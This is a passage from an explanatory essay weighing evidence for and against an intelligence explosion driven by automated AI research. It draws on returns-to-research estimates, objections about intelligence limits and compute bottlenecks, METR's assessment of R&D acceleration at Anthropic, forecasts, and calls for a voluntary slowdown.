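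The outcome therefore depends on whether the research workforce grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses estimates of this for AI software. The paper uses the *returns to research effort*, or *r*, which compares how much extra research labour speeds up progress with how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In the paper's model, *r* is above 1 exactly when φ is above 1.

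The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. When Chan and colleagues put the averages into their model, φ is about 1.39. In the model, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After roughly a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

These numbers are very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values of *r* below 1. The averages also imply that doubling the research effort would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers often duplicate each other's work. One likely reason for the high figure is that computing power was growing quickly in the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Other biases may make the estimates too low, since most estimates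 leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training.

Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because there are physical limits to how good software can get. Their calculation therefore supports the view that there could be a burst of very rapid progress. Thorstad mainly disputes a stronger claim, that acceleration would continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The evidence for that claim is much weaker.

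### Is there a limit to intelligence?

Skill at noughts and crosses has a limit, because nobody can play better than perfectly, however fast they think. Hutter asks whether intelligence in general has a limit too. He uses a formal measure that scores every possible agent between 0 and 1 by how well it would do on average across all kinds of environment, with simpler environments counting for more. Intelligence on this measure can therefore never become infinite. The highest score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which no computer could run exactly.

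A ceiling on intelligence would prevent an important explosion only if people were already close to it. Chess has a ceiling too, since a perfect strategy exists, but the best human players were far enough below it for programs to beat them easily. Hutter doubts that people are near the limit of intelligence in general, though he can't rule it out. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had reached the limit just recently.

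Hutter also shows that whether growth in intelligence looks infinite can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a chess program's score, *I*, rises steadily from 0 to a perfect 1. If we measure its ability by 1 ÷ (1 − *I*) instead, the measured ability becomes infinite when *I* reaches 1, although the program plays no differently. It is therefore better to ask what machines can do, and how soon, than whether their intelligence will grow exponentially.

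### Is human level a special point?

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway growth in intelligence unlikely. He argued that human intelligence is just one region on a scale that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, so there is no reason to expect progress to take off when machines pass it. People are the only animals that can design intelligent machines, but they and the machines they design may not be intelligent enough to start runaway growth.

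Walsh is right that nothing about the human brain guarantees a threshold. But human level still matters because people currently do the research. Once a machine can do a researcher's job, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a day of one researcher's work takes 500,000 tokens, that would equal the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

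An intelligence explosion could also begin gradually, because AI that can do half of a researcher's work may speed up research before it can do the rest.

Walsh thinks a stronger objection is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving your own ability to do it. In 2016 he pointed out that neural networks had got much better at recognising speech without getting any better at designing neural networks. That is no longer true, since AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it. But his distinction is still useful, because a system that writes code to test other people's ideas may not be able to think of a better way to learn.

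### Chips, experiments and training runs

The need for physical infrastructure might also delay an intelligence explosion. Thorstad points out that better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and that people can't make all of these thousands of times faster overnight. One slow stage can hold up everything else, as it can in a drug trial.

The usual reply is that better software could be enough, because it gets more out of existing chips. But AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and millions of artificial researchers would also need chips to run on. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) investigate how far research labour can replace computing power. If AI research is like a bakery with one oven, where hiring a tenth baker adds little, then adding researchers without adding chips won't help much.

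It is unclear whether better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that it couldn't if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. It might if small experiments reliably show what will work in large models. Training a leading model can also take three months or more. If every generation needed a new run of that length, there could be at most four generations a year, however fast the researchers thought. Companies can improve a model after its main training, but nobody knows by how much.

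### What METR measured at Anthropic

AI companies publish impressive figures about their use of AI in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Chan and colleagues cite the company's own count, in which AI did 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

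These figures measure activity rather than progress. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) points out that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He concludes from standard economic models that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

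Staff who use Anthropic's most capable internal model give a much higher figure, estimating that it makes them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But the estimate comes from informal polls and interviews. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May 2026, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge such things accurately.

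The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

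Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. A real acceleration seems likely, but "twice as fast" is only a rough figure.

How much of the acceleration comes from AI is a matter of judgement. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause it, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying the details could help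 other companies go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that the doubling understates AI's effect. AI speeds up research work but doesn't directly supply more chips or data, so the work must have become far more than twice as fast. This is plausible, but it counts against an explosion, because a very large increase in research work would then produce a much smaller increase in progress.

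Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the line through Anthropic's test scores became about twice as steep around October 2025. An explosion would require more than one such doubling. The line would have to keep getting steeper as better AI kept making research faster. A year of measurements is too short to show whether that is happening, because the three growth curves look much alike in their early years.

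### What people forecast

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The main dispute is whether it will compound. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but bottlenecks are much harder to find in advance.

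Some past forecasts were too cautious. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months. They say productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

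Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable and that "We are not there yet", but in November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks it has already crossed that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by July. But a company could cross the threshold while people still made all the important decisions, so crossing it wouldn't show that AI can build its successors alone.

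People might also choose to stop. Chalmers thought in 2010 that the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was a lack of will to continue, or a deliberate effort to prevent it. In September 2026 Amodei called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. If companies slow down and no explosion follows, that won't refute Chalmers's argument, which only covers what happens if nothing prevents one.
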